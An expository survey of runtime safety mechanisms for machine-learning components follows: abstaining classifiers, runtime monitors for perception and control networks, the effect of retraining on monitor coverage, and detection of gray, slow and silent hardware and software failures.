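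The tests were artificial. The researchers left some kinds of attack or failure out of the training data, and created unfamiliar images by rotating pictures 90 degrees, adding noise or changing the colours. Real changes, such as a dirty lens or a new type of vehicle, may be harder to recognise.

The researchers also chose the share of unfamiliar inputs, which strongly affects the results. In MetroPT, the oil leaks absent from the training data made up 12% of the test records. If such failures made up one record in 1,000 instead, and the input check stayed as accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar records, nearly half its abstentions would discard right answers, compared with less than 1% in the test. This is because the check would still wrongly withhold answers for almost one in 1,000 familiar records, nearly as many records as there were failures.

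It is also unclear how well the input checks would recognise a kind of failure that nobody anticipated. The checks are classifiers trained on examples of familiar and unfamiliar data to tell the two apart, but Zoppi and colleagues do not state which unfamiliar examples they used. If these resembled the unfamiliar data in the test, the results are too optimistic.

### Several classifiers together

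In 2025 Zoppi and colleagues extended their work to nine designs. Besides the three kinds of check, these include a watchdog timer, a classifier with a built-in trust score, and four ways of combining several fail-controlled classifiers. They tested seven of the nine, leaving out the timer and the built-in score. The four combinations work as follows:

- Recovery blocks run the classifiers one after another and deliver the first answer that passes its checks.
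- Voting runs them in parallel and delivers an answer if enough of them agree.
- Weighted voting gives more influence to classifiers that are rarely wrong.
- Stacking passes their answers and trust scores to a further classifier, which makes the final decision.

Voting left the fewest errors overall, but only stacking increased the number of correct answers. On MetroPT, stacking achieved almost perfect accuracy because the final classifier learned that a record probably shows a failure when the other classifiers abstain. This works when there are only two possible answers and everything unfamiliar is a failure, as in the test. If an engineer installed a new pump that made normal operation look unfamiliar, the final classifier would probably raise false alarms.

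The designs also differed greatly in how often they abstained on unfamiliar inputs. For the table, the checks were applied to a random forest on the three sets of records and to DenseNet, an image network, on three sets of pictures:

| Design | Network attacks | Software errors | MetroPT | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output check, threshold 0.8 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 26–90% |
| Input check | 83% | 82% | 100% | 83–99% |
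| Voting | 83% | 82% | 100% | 25–90% |
| Recovery blocks that end with a classifier that rarely or never abstains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11–82% |
| Stacking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20–90% |

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong answer, so a low figure is not necessarily bad. In the network data, unfamiliar attacks made up 20% of the test inputs, and the input check withheld the answers to 83% of them, or 16.6% of all inputs. But the wrong answers it withheld, including those to familiar inputs, amounted to only 9.8% of all inputs. The check therefore also withheld the forest's correct answers to unfamiliar attacks on at least 6.8% of all inputs.

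Like separately written programs, the classifiers tended to fail on the same inputs. A decision tree and a logistic regression, each with an output check, delivered wrong answers on 10.4% and 8.4% of inputs, averaged over the three sets of records. Both were wrong on 6% of inputs, but would have been wrong together on only about 0.8% if their errors had been independent.

### SPROUT

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPROUT, a more elaborate wrapper that can be used with any classifier without access to its internal workings. SPROUT combines nine kinds of uncertainty measure. Some use the classifier's own probabilities. Others check whether different classifiers agree with it, whether it gives the same answer for similar training examples, or how accurately an autoencoder, a network that compresses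 and reconstructs data, can reproduce the input.

Another classifier, the adjudicator, uses these measures to decide whether to deliver the answer. Because its input is only the measures, not the original data, it can learn from one task what errors look like in another. Khokhar and colleagues used 31 tabular datasets and four image datasets. For the tabular data, they trained the adjudicator on more than 13 million results from nine classifiers on 26 datasets, then tested it on the other five. They repeated this with different selections of datasets.

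SPROUT did best with a logistic regression on the network data set SDN20, where it cut errors from 22.63% to zero with 22.64% abstentions, so almost every withheld answer was wrong. With AlexNet on the food pictures in Food-101, it cut errors from 16.69% to 3.28%. It caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10, another picture set, but made little difference on two more, Flower and FER2013. It also at least halved the errors of classifiers that learn without labelled examples.

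Most of the useful information came from other models. In the adjudicator for tabular data, the classifier's own top probability accounted for less than 3% of the measures' total importance. Disagreement among decision trees trained on different parts of the data accounted for 29%, and agreement with XGBoost for 19%. For images, agreement with five other networks accounted for 48%.

This makes the result on SDN20 less impressive. SPROUT checked logistic regression, a simple model, with stronger models. A designer who can run XGBoost as a checker could use its answers instead. Khokhar and colleagues compare SPROUT only with classifiers that never abstain, so it is unclear how much SPROUT gains over a well-fitted threshold on the classifier's own probabilities.

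Checking also takes time. SPROUT made classification about four times slower for labelled tabular data and five times slower for images. If a car's pedestrian detector needs 40 ms per picture, a fivefold increase brings this to 200 ms. In that time, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 6 m. For systems with tight deadlines, Khokhar and colleagues suggest using only the measures that are quicker to compute, at some loss of effectiveness.

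### Confident errors and unfamiliar inputs

An output check depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones, which may no longer hold when conditions change. With a fitted threshold on MetroPT, the check withheld 12.79% of XGBoost's answers. Of those, 8.91% were wrong, compared with 12.57% for a random selection. XGBoost was therefore slightly more confident on average when it was wrong than when it was right. Withholding more answers using the same confidence measure would be a poor way to remove the remaining errors.

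An input check avoids this problem because it does not use the classifier's confidence. But a usable check has to accept nearly all familiar inputs, so it will also accept any unfamiliar input that looks like them. A picture of a child in a dark coat at night may differ from a picture of an empty road by only a few dozen dark pixels. If the check accepts both as ordinary night scenes, it can't catch the classifier's error. A stricter check would also reject more pictures of empty roads.

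More training data of the same kind doesn't remove this limit, because familiar examples contain no information about which new inputs will occur. If a check accepts any inputs at all, the unfamiliar ones could all be among those it accepts. Any guarantee that it will recognise a given share of unfamiliar inputs must therefore assume something about what they look like. Adding a different sensor can help, since the child may be easy to tell from the road in a thermal image.

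Zoppi and colleagues report that researchers have tested most confidence measures only on data from the same population as the training data. They consider overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs an open problem, for which there are suggestions but no best practice.

### Abstention by language models

Language models can abstain in words, for example by replying that they don't know or that a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, fail to do this on unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain when it isn't, and it proposes a method for making better use of that information. Both studies date from mid-2025, so newer models may behave differently.

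Even a successful abstention is hard for other software to recognise, because it arrives on time as ordinary text. *AbstentionBench* uses a second language model to judge whether a reply is an abstention. Under that model's instructions, "I don't know", a statement of high uncertainty or an objection to the question all count, but a direct answer without enough caveats does not. A program that acts on the replies has to make the same judgement and can get it wrong. Designers can avoid this by requiring a separate field that contains either "answered" or "abstained", but a model that answers when it should abstain will probably also put "answered" in the field.

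### How abstaining differs from failing silent

An abstaining model and a fail-silent computer both turn wrong outputs into missing ones, and both depend on checks that catch only some errors. They differ mainly in the evidence those checks can use. Repeating a calculation and comparing the results can prove that hardware has made an error, but it does not reveal a model's errors, so the wrapper has to rely on signs that only tend to accompany them.

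On CICIDS18, the wrapper let through 18% of the forest's errors, while the MARS computer with checksums and double calculation let through 0.5% of the errors caused by heavy ions. The wrapper also withheld many right answers, whereas a fail-silent computer that is working correctly rarely stops.

Model errors are also far more frequent than hardware faults. Suppose a detector produces 20 lists a second, 1% of them are wrong, and a check catches 99.9% of the wrong ones, which is much better than any result on CICIDS18. One wrong list would still get through every 83 minutes on average. Not every wrong list is dangerous, and errors tend to come in runs, but even the loosest limit usually set for safety-critical systems allows only one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

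A model may abstain on one picture and answer on the next, unlike a fail-silent computer, which stays silent once it stops. If a pedestrian detector abstains by sending nothing, a planner with a 160 ms timeout won't react to a single missing list. In fog, the detector may abstain on every picture, and the planner will then treat it as crashed. The wrapper can avoid both problems by reporting each abstention in its regular message, so that the planner can respond immediately instead of waiting for the timeout.

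## Can a separate monitor stop a learned component in time?

A monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a learned component while it runs and can block its output. The monitor is typically simpler than the component. It only has to recognise dangerous outputs, which is often easier than finding the right one, and engineers can test a simple program more thoroughly than a neural network. A monitor can also use evidence that confidence thresholds and wrappers such as SPROUT lack, like a second sensor or the laws of motion.

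### Monitoring the machine's motion

An early version of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and co-authors proposed in 1994 for trying out new controllers safely. It has a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) applies it to machines controlled by neural networks.

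In their design, a program called a hypervisor divides one chip between two virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, each with its own processor cores and memory. One runs the neural network under Linux, and the other runs the monitor, the safe controller and the software that drives the motors. Every command from the network has to pass through the second machine, where the monitor can block it.

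The first test used a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to balance upright. Every 2 ms, the monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where x contains the angles of the arm and the rod and their rates of change. The matrix P is chosen so that the safe controller can still recover the rod whenever the index is below 1. In a simplified version, the index might be (θ/10)² + (ω/100)², where θ is the rod's angle from the vertical in degrees and ω is its speed in degrees per second. The network would then keep control at 6° and 60° per second, where the index is 0.72, but the safe controller would take over at 8° and 80° per second, where it is 1.28. The network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching.

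The monitor also checks that the network's latest command is recent, so a late or hung network triggers the same switch. In 10,000 measurements, the full cycle from sensor reading to network command took 0.29 to 3.98 ms, so the slowest cycle finished just within the 4 ms control period. When the researchers pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the safe controller stabilised it.

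One wrong command could still move the rod beyond recovery before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the next state and check that instead. Nesti and colleagues left out this step because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The problem never arose in their tests.

This monitor doesn't have to judge the network's answer, because a formula defines danger and the sensors measure everything in the formula. Perception is harder to monitor. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) compare a factory robot with a car. The robot's monitor can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle detected by a laser. A car that stopped for every such obstacle would be of little use, so its emergency braking has to distinguish pedestrians from other vehicles.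 A simple laser signal doesn't contain that information, and raw camera pixels can't provide it until a learned component has interpreted them.

### Monitoring inputs, activations and outputs

Schotschneider and colleagues group monitors for perception networks by whether they examine the network's input, its internal activations or its output.

An input monitor checks whether a picture resembles the training pictures. One common method, which SPROUT also uses, is to reconstruct the picture with an autoencoder. Autoencoders reconstruct familiar pictures well, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar picture. Suppose the mean squared error is usually 0.010, on a scale where the largest possible error for a pixel is 1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0.020. Thick fog changes most of the picture and may well push the error above that limit.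 But a distant pedestrian might cover only 600 of a million pixels. Even if all 600 had the largest possible error, the mean would rise by at most 0.0006, to 0.0106, and the monitor would raise no alarm. Ferreira and colleagues add that an autoencoder and the monitored network may learn different features from the same data, so a picture that is easy for one can be hard for the other.

A monitor of internal activations avoids this mismatch by examining the network itself. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record which neurons in a layer near the output are active. Many networks set negative values to zero, so each neuron can be recorded as on (1) or off (0), and the layer as a string of bits. After training, they run the training pictures through the network again and, for each class, store the bit strings of the pictures it classifies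 correctly. In operation, if the network classifies a picture as a stop sign, the monitor compares the picture's bit string with those stored for stop signs.

The comparison uses the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. If the stored string is 10110010 and the new one is 10010011, the distance is 2 because they differ in the third and eighth positions. A computer takes the exclusive-or of the two strings, which gives 00100001, and counts the ones, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes for later versions. The monitor raises an alarm if no stored string lies within a chosen distance of the new one.

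This distance determines how strict the monitor is. For a layer of 40 neurons, allowing a distance of 2 means that each stored string also admits 820 others. Cheng and colleagues tested such a layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a network that got 1.19% of the test images wrong. The last two columns follow from their results:

| Allowed distance | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Errors caught | Right answers flagged |
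|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

At a distance of 2, the monitor rarely raises an alarm, but it misses five out of six errors. In a second test, on traffic signs, the researchers built a monitor for the stop sign alone, using only the 21 of 84 neurons that most influenced the answer. It flagged 33% of images at a distance of 0 and 4.6% at a distance of 3. More than half of those flagged at a distance of 3 were errors.

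Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a learned one because every alarm guarantees that no stored string is within the allowed distance. The alarm shows that the string is novel, but the component's answer may still be right. On the digits, even at a distance of 2, two-thirds of the alarms were for right answers.

Other activation monitors store the range of values that each neuron took during training. A monitor with a single set of ranges can accept combinations of values that never occurred in training. If two neurons were always either both near 0 or both near 5, the monitor would still accept a picture that puts one near 0 and the other near 5, because each value is within its neuron's range.

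An output monitor looks for results that don't make sense. One method that Ferreira and colleagues describe checks for flickering, since a real object shouldn't keep appearing and disappearing in successive pictures. If the detector lists a pedestrian in pictures 1, 2 and 4 but not in picture 3, it probably made a mistake in picture 3. But the monitor can confirm this only at picture 4, after the planner has received the wrong list. The method also can't detect the failure if the pedestrian never appears on any list, because there is no flicker.

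Researchers don't yet know which of these methods works best. Ferreira and colleagues report that published experiments conflict, and that several methods that had done well in their original papers did poorly in one comparison. One reason is that many monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, but a network can be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks and recommend combining several.

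### FAME: a rule for pedestrian detection

Engineers can also write down how a correct detector should behave and check its output against that rule. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, do this with a system called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured quantities may change over time. One of their examples is:

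G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". Whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 m away, the detector's confidence must therefore exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Software turns each rule into a small monitoring program. In the experiment, monitoring used less than 0.1% of the network's computing time and under 1 MB of memory.

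The experiment used a slightly different rule. While an object that the network classified as a pedestrian was within a 30-metre cone ahead of the car, the network's confidence had to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of the pictures. The network was YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, and the car drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. Yang and Wang ran 100 normal scenarios with clear visibility and 100 hard ones with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians.

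The detector violated the requirement in 31 of the hard scenarios without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor detected 29 of these violations (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in the normal scenarios. In one of the detected failures, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three pictures. In another, glare made the network miss a pedestrian for 12 pictures in a row. The monitor tracks objects over time, so it raised an alarm when a nearby pedestrian vanished from the output without leaving the cone.

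The detection rate is uncertain because it is based on only 31 failures. The exact 95% confidence interval for 29 detections out of 31 is 78.6% to 99.2%, and it assumes that future failures resemble those in the simulator. Yang and Wang calculate a similar interval for the false alarm rate in normal scenarios, with an upper limit of 3.6%.

Both misses happened because the network gave a pedestrian another label, such as "statue", with high confidence. The rule applied only to objects that the network had classified as pedestrians, so it didn't cover this mistake. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian a statue.

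A simulator can check that rule because it has a record of every pedestrian. A monitor on the road has no such record, and if it could reliably tell which objects are pedestrians, the car could use it in place of the network. The original rule has the same problem, because if the network never classifies a person as a pedestrian, the rule never applies and the monitor reports no violation. The 93.5% detection rate therefore covers failures in which the network usually recognised the pedestrian at some point.

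A deployed monitor needs other evidence that a person may be there. It could store earlier labels and raise an alarm when an object's label changes from pedestrian to statue, but this works only if the network's first label was right. It could also compare the network's list of objects with data from a laser scanner (LiDAR) or a second camera. Ferreira and colleagues describe both comparisons as ways to find errors in perception. A laser scanner would detect a solid object where the network reports a statue, but not whether the object is a person. The designers could then make the car keep clear of any object of that size, whatever its label. The car would brake for more harmless objects, but the monitor would no longer have to recognize pedestrians.

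### KGFP: predicting missed people

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) present KGFP, a monitor meant to predict from the camera picture alone whether a detector has missed at least one person. KGFP compares the internal activations of the detector, a YOLOv8 network, with a description of the same picture by DINO, a general-purpose image network trained on unlabeled pictures.

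KGFP converts each network's information into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Its training pictures were marked "safe" if the detector had found everyone and "unsafe" if it had missed anyone. Training makes the angle small for safe pictures and large for unsafe ones. In operation, the monitor accepts a picture only if the cosine of the angle is above 0.843.

Meaningless input should lead to an alarm, because two random lists of 64 numbers are almost at right angles, with a cosine that typically differs from 0 by only about 0.125. In the same way, a broken wire stops a machine built to shut down when the current fails. Zimmermann and colleagues also expect an alarm when either network encounters something new.

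They set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of safe pictures, then measured how many people the detector had found in the accepted ones. The familiar pictures came from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and the unfamiliar ones from six other sets, such as drawings and scenes in bad weather.

| Pictures | People found, all pictures | People found, pictures accepted by KGFP | Best result of another monitor |
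|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Bad weather | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Average of the six unfamiliar sets | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

KGFP clearly helps on familiar photographs, where three monitors that only detect unfamiliar inputs barely improved on having no monitor. This supports the view that detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are different problems. However, the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the photographs KGFP accepted.

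The gain is small on unfamiliar pictures. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but its results show an average of 34.2% for unfamiliar ones. Among the tattoo pictures that the monitor accepted, the detector missed 88% of the people. New kinds of picture therefore don't reliably produce the large angle that the design depends on. Tattoos and sketches will rarely appear in a car's camera images, so the weather result is more relevant. The share of people missed in that test fell by about a sixth, from 33.9% to 28.6%.

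KGFP also lacks the simplicity that makes monitors attractive, because it has to run DINO, a network with 86 million parameters, alongside the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this adds significant computing time but did not measure the delay. They suggest checking only every few pictures, which would save computation but delay the alarm.

### When the monitor shares the component's errors

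A monitor is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the component it checks. The two can share a sensor, a computer, training data or a mistaken assumption by their designers.

Different designs reduce this risk but don't remove it. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programs, written separately from one specification, processed a million test cases. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and different people make similar mistakes on them. Learned models of different kinds also share errors, as Zoppi and colleagues found with their decision tree and logistic regression.

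Using a different sensor avoids some of these shared errors, since glare that blinds a camera has much less effect on a laser scanner. But the designers have to check which sensors each part uses. In the second test by Nesti and colleagues, a neural network steered a small rover along a corridor using distances from a laser scanner, and the monitor relied only on the same scanner. The camera was used only to recognise a code at the end of the corridor. If the scanner overestimated the distance to a wall, both the network and the monitor would be wrong. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults, which they did not build.

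Independence also matters for certification. According to Yang and Wang, ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, calls for independent safety mechanisms that detect a sufficient share of failures. It also lets engineers divide a strict requirement between two independent parts. Requirements range from level A to level D, the strictest. Yang and Wang propose pairing a network that performs a level D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as B. But a level D requirement can be split into two level B requirements only if the network also meets level B. If nobody can show that it does, the monitor has to meet level D by itself.

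Yang and Wang write that the newer ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, has clauses on monitoring in operation, risk control and human oversight. They say it also calls for continuous improvement over the vehicle's life, and they propose using FAME's recorded alarms to retrain the network and correct the rules.

### Why retraining can weaken a monitor

Retraining a network can also change its monitor's detection coverage, because coverage depends on which dangerous situations the network causes. Suppose a driving network causes one dangerous situation every 10,000 km, and its monitor prevents 99% of the resulting crashes in tests. These figures imply one crash per million kilometres only if coverage stays at 99%. Improving the network won't necessarily reduce crashes, since the monitor may miss more of the dangerous situations that remain.

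For example, suppose a monitor prevents 90% of crashes with obstacles straight ahead but only 20% of crashes from the side. The first version of a network causes 80 dangerous situations straight ahead and 20 from the side, so 8 + 16 = 24 end in a crash. After more training, it causes 20 straight ahead and 30 from the side. The number of dangerous situations has halved, but 2 + 24 = 26 now end in a crash.

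Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in CARLA. They saved a driving network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each on 2,400 simulated trips. The monitor used a laser scanner and ordinary software, with no learned parts, and braked if the car came too close to an obstacle. The researchers recorded each trip without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds before the crash. C2 and C5 were the two safest versions without a monitor:

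| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Crashes the monitor prevented, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

C5 was safer than C2 in all four kinds of traffic without the monitor, but more dangerous with it. The reversal was greatest with twice the vehicles, where C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor and 18% more often with it. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and assumed it was the same for C5 would have underestimated C5's crash rate with the monitor by 39% on average.

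The network was poorly trained and crashed far more often than any real car would, so Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof only that the effect can occur, not that it is common. This still refutes the assumption that a safer network always makes a safer car. They conclude that engineers must test the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. A coverage figure applies only to the mix of failures in the test, as with the assumption coverage of a fail-silent computer.

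### False alarms and the time left to act

Designers could raise coverage by making the monitor stricter, but false alarms limit how strict it can be. KGFP was set to wrongly reject 5% of safe pictures, which at 20 pictures a second means an average of one false alarm every second. The most tolerant digit monitor flagged only 0.4% of right answers, but at the same speed that would still mean a false alarm about every 12 seconds. FAME had no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, but the upper limit on its false-alarm rate, 3.6%, is still high for a car. If each scenario represented a minute of driving, that rate would mean a false alarm every 28 minutes.

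A false alarm can be dangerous if it makes the car brake hard. Terrosi and colleagues note that other vehicles often hit automated test cars from behind after such braking. Their simulation left out this risk, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was about to happen. The monitor also raised alerts at other times, in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that is an average of one every 10 to 25 seconds, although alerts probably came in groups. If the car had braked each time, the monitor might have looked much less useful.

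A designer can suppress isolated false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce KGFP's false alarms from one a second to one every seven minutes. Successive pictures are alike, so the real reduction is likely to be much smaller. Waiting for two more pictures also takes 100 ms, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m.

FAME's rule involves a similar delay. If the monitor checks the confidence over the last 20 pictures, or one second, it allows the detector to fall short in two of them and raises the alarm at the third. With a longer window, the monitor would tolerate more brief lapses but take longer to raise the alarm. With a window of 30 pictures or more, the three weak pictures in the mailbox case would not have broken the rule.

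The distance at which the rule applies also limits the car's speed. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and reaches full braking half a second after the detector's first mistake, it can stop within 30 m only from speeds up to about 66 km/h. With a delay of a full second, the limit falls to about 55 km/h. At 108 km/h (30 m/s), braking alone takes 56 m, so an alarm about a pedestrian 30 m away would come too late even with no delay.

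The rover was an easier case because it was slow and could safely stop at any time. Nesti and colleagues defined three zones around it. The monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was in the outer zone and to 1 m/s when one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The scanner delivered new data every 100 ms, and at its top speed of about 3 m/s the rover could travel 0.3 m in that time. The researchers checked the front zones by driving the rover at a wall at nearly top speed. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it during a run, the monitor ordered a stop within one 100 ms cycle.

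They made the zones smaller at the sides because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe because the network could not normally command more than 1 m/s. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's commands, the rover swayed from side to side and came too close to the walls. The monitor therefore slowed it down repeatedly, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

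## How are partial, slow and gradual failures detected?

A component can also fail partially. It may answer only some requests, take ten times as long as usual, or make slightly more mistakes every week. Its messages keep arriving and most look normal, so no timeout expires, and a monitor that checks one output at a time may miss the failure. Detecting it usually requires evidence from outside the component or from many of its outputs together.

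### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) bases its definition of gray failure on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A gray failure occurs when at least one application that uses a system finds it unhealthy while the system's observer, the part that checks its health, finds it healthy.

| | Observer finds the system healthy | Observer finds the system unhealthy |
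|---|---|---|
| All applications find it healthy | Normal operation, or a fault with no visible effect yet | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| At least one application finds it unhealthy | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, such as a crash |

In a simple example of partial failure, the module that handles requests is stuck while the module that sends heartbeats still runs. In a real case, some virtual machines had lost their network connection but still passed heartbeats to a program on the same physical machine, which forwarded them over its own working connection. The management software therefore treated the virtual machines as healthy until a customer complained.

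Spare parts can make a gray failure worse. In a data centre, traffic is routed around a core switch that has crashed, but not around one that drops packets at random. If a request requires m messages and each passes through one of n core switches at random, the chance that at least one message passes through the bad switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With 16 switches, this is 6% for one message and 99.8% for 100. With 32 switches, it is still 96% for 100 messages, and having more switches makes it more likely that at least one is bad.

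Automatic repair can also do harm. One Azure storage server was short of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that assigned new data. The server kept receiving data, crashed, rebooted and received more. A failure detector eventually took it out of service, which put more load on the remaining servers until some of them failed in the same way.

Gray failures often begin as faults that the system can tolerate. A program with a memory leak, for instance, first runs normally, then slows down for its users, and finally crashes. A detector that reacts only to the crash misses the period when repair would have been easiest.

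### Slow hardware and partly broken software

*Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 114 reports, from 14 companies, universities and national laboratories, of hardware that still worked but had become unexpectedly slow. In one report, a network card dropped from a billion bits per second to a thousand and slowed a cluster of 100 machines, because jobs waiting for the card took up slots on healthy machines. In another, a fan stopped, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks.

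Hardware often becomes slow because it corrects its own errors. A disk retries a failed read, and memory corrects a flipped bit, without reporting the error to the software. These corrections take little time while errors are rare, but a worn device can spend most of its time on them. Gunawi and colleagues therefore want devices to report when they correct errors unusually often.

Operators found 1% of the problems within minutes, 10% in hours, 11% in days, 18% in weeks and 23% in months. The detection time is unknown for the other 37%. About two-thirds of the problems with a known detection time took weeks or months to find. The cause was often far from the symptom. One manufacturer spent months trying to reproduce a slowdown at its sea-level test site, but the hardware slowed down only at high altitude.

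The study can't show how common slow hardware is. Engineers wrote the reports from memory, mostly about severe incidents, and one report may cover many occurrences of the same problem. Gunawi and colleagues believe that many more cases went unnoticed.

*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examined 100 failures in which a program kept running but lost some of its functions. The sample came from bug reports marked as critical, with 20 failures from each of five widely used server programs. In 48 cases some function was stuck, and in 17 an operation had become extremely slow. Another 15 were silent, with lost, corrupted or wrong data. A specific condition in the environment, the input or another process triggered 71 of the failures, so they would have been hard to find by testing before release. In 68 cases the program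 could not recover without a restart or repair. The median diagnosis took six days and five hours.

One of the incidents involved ZooKeeper, a service that helps programs on different computers coordinate. As Lou and colleagues describe it, the server returned "I'm OK" to the standard health check and still handled reads, but every write timed out. A thread had locked a piece of data to copy it out, and the copying had blocked. The problem soon came back after the server was restarted.

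Most of these failures delayed something, so a user waiting for the affected function could notice them. Silent failures probably make up a larger share of a learned component's failures, because it computes a wrong answer as quickly as a right one.

### Watchdogs that do real work

Ordinary health checks are too simple to expose most partial failures. Lou and colleagues' tool, OmegaGen, searches a program's source code for operations likely to fail in service, such as writing to a disk or waiting for another process, and builds small checks from them. These checks run regularly inside the same process as the main program. In the ZooKeeper case, the check would include the operation that blocked, so it would block too and show where the problem was. The checks use copies of the program's current data and redirect their writes to avoid changing real files.

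Lou and colleagues reproduced 22 real failures in six systems. OmegaGen's checks detected 20 of them, in a median time of 4.2 seconds, and located 18. The best handwritten detector found 11 and located eight. However, most of a trained model's errors come from calculations that give the same wrong result every time. OmegaGen deliberately leaves these calculations out, on the grounds that developers should find such errors before release.

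Watchdogs of this type can also run outside the system they check. The monitoring tool in *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) regularly creates, reads, writes and deletes files on a live storage system, which covers all the operations that serve its users. But any set of checks will probably miss some failures. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (Wu, Pan and Huang, 2024) reports 20 new bugs that cause partial failures, found by injecting faults into the latest versions of six heavily tested systems.

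### Reports from a component's users

The best evidence that a component is failing often comes from the programs that use it. When a program's request to another component fails, the program usually records the error in its own log and tries again. Its developers have little reason to make it report the error elsewhere. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes Panorama, a system that uses these errors to detect failures. Panorama analyses a program's source code to find where it handles errors from other components, and adds code there to report each error to a shared service. It detected all 15 gray failures that Huang and colleagues reproduced, each in less than seven seconds, while existing methods detected only one within 300 seconds.

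Lou and colleagues point out that Panorama is limited to what users can observe from outside. If a background task inside a database stops, Panorama may miss it because no user is waiting for it. Panorama also can't locate a fault within the process.

Combining reports from many users can narrow down the source of a failure. If a virtual machine in Azure crashes because it can't reach its disk, the fault may be in the machine, the network or the storage. *Deepview* describes a tool that combines reports of disk failures from many machines with a map of how the parts connect, then uses statistics to find the part most likely to have caused them. The tool reduced unexplained disk failures from tens of thousands to several hundred, and the time to detect incidents to under ten minutes.

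### Processors that calculate wrongly

A defective processor may return a wrong number on time without causing any error that users would notice and report. Specialists call this silent data corruption. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators of large data centres have found such defects in about one processor in a thousand. Unlike a bit flipped by radiation, the defect stays in the chip, but it may cause errors only at certain temperatures or with certain programs.

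Chatzopoulos and colleagues simulated about 225,000 defective chips, each running 30 programs. A fault in the circuit that adds whole numbers usually crashed the program, because programs use that circuit to calculate memory addresses. Faults in vector units, which process several numbers at once, caused silent corruption several orders of magnitude more often than faults in the adder did. A neural network running on an ordinary processor does most of its arithmetic in vector units. The study gives only relative rates, because manufacturers and operators keep the true numbers of defects confidential. The simulated faults were permanent, but many real faults are intermittent.

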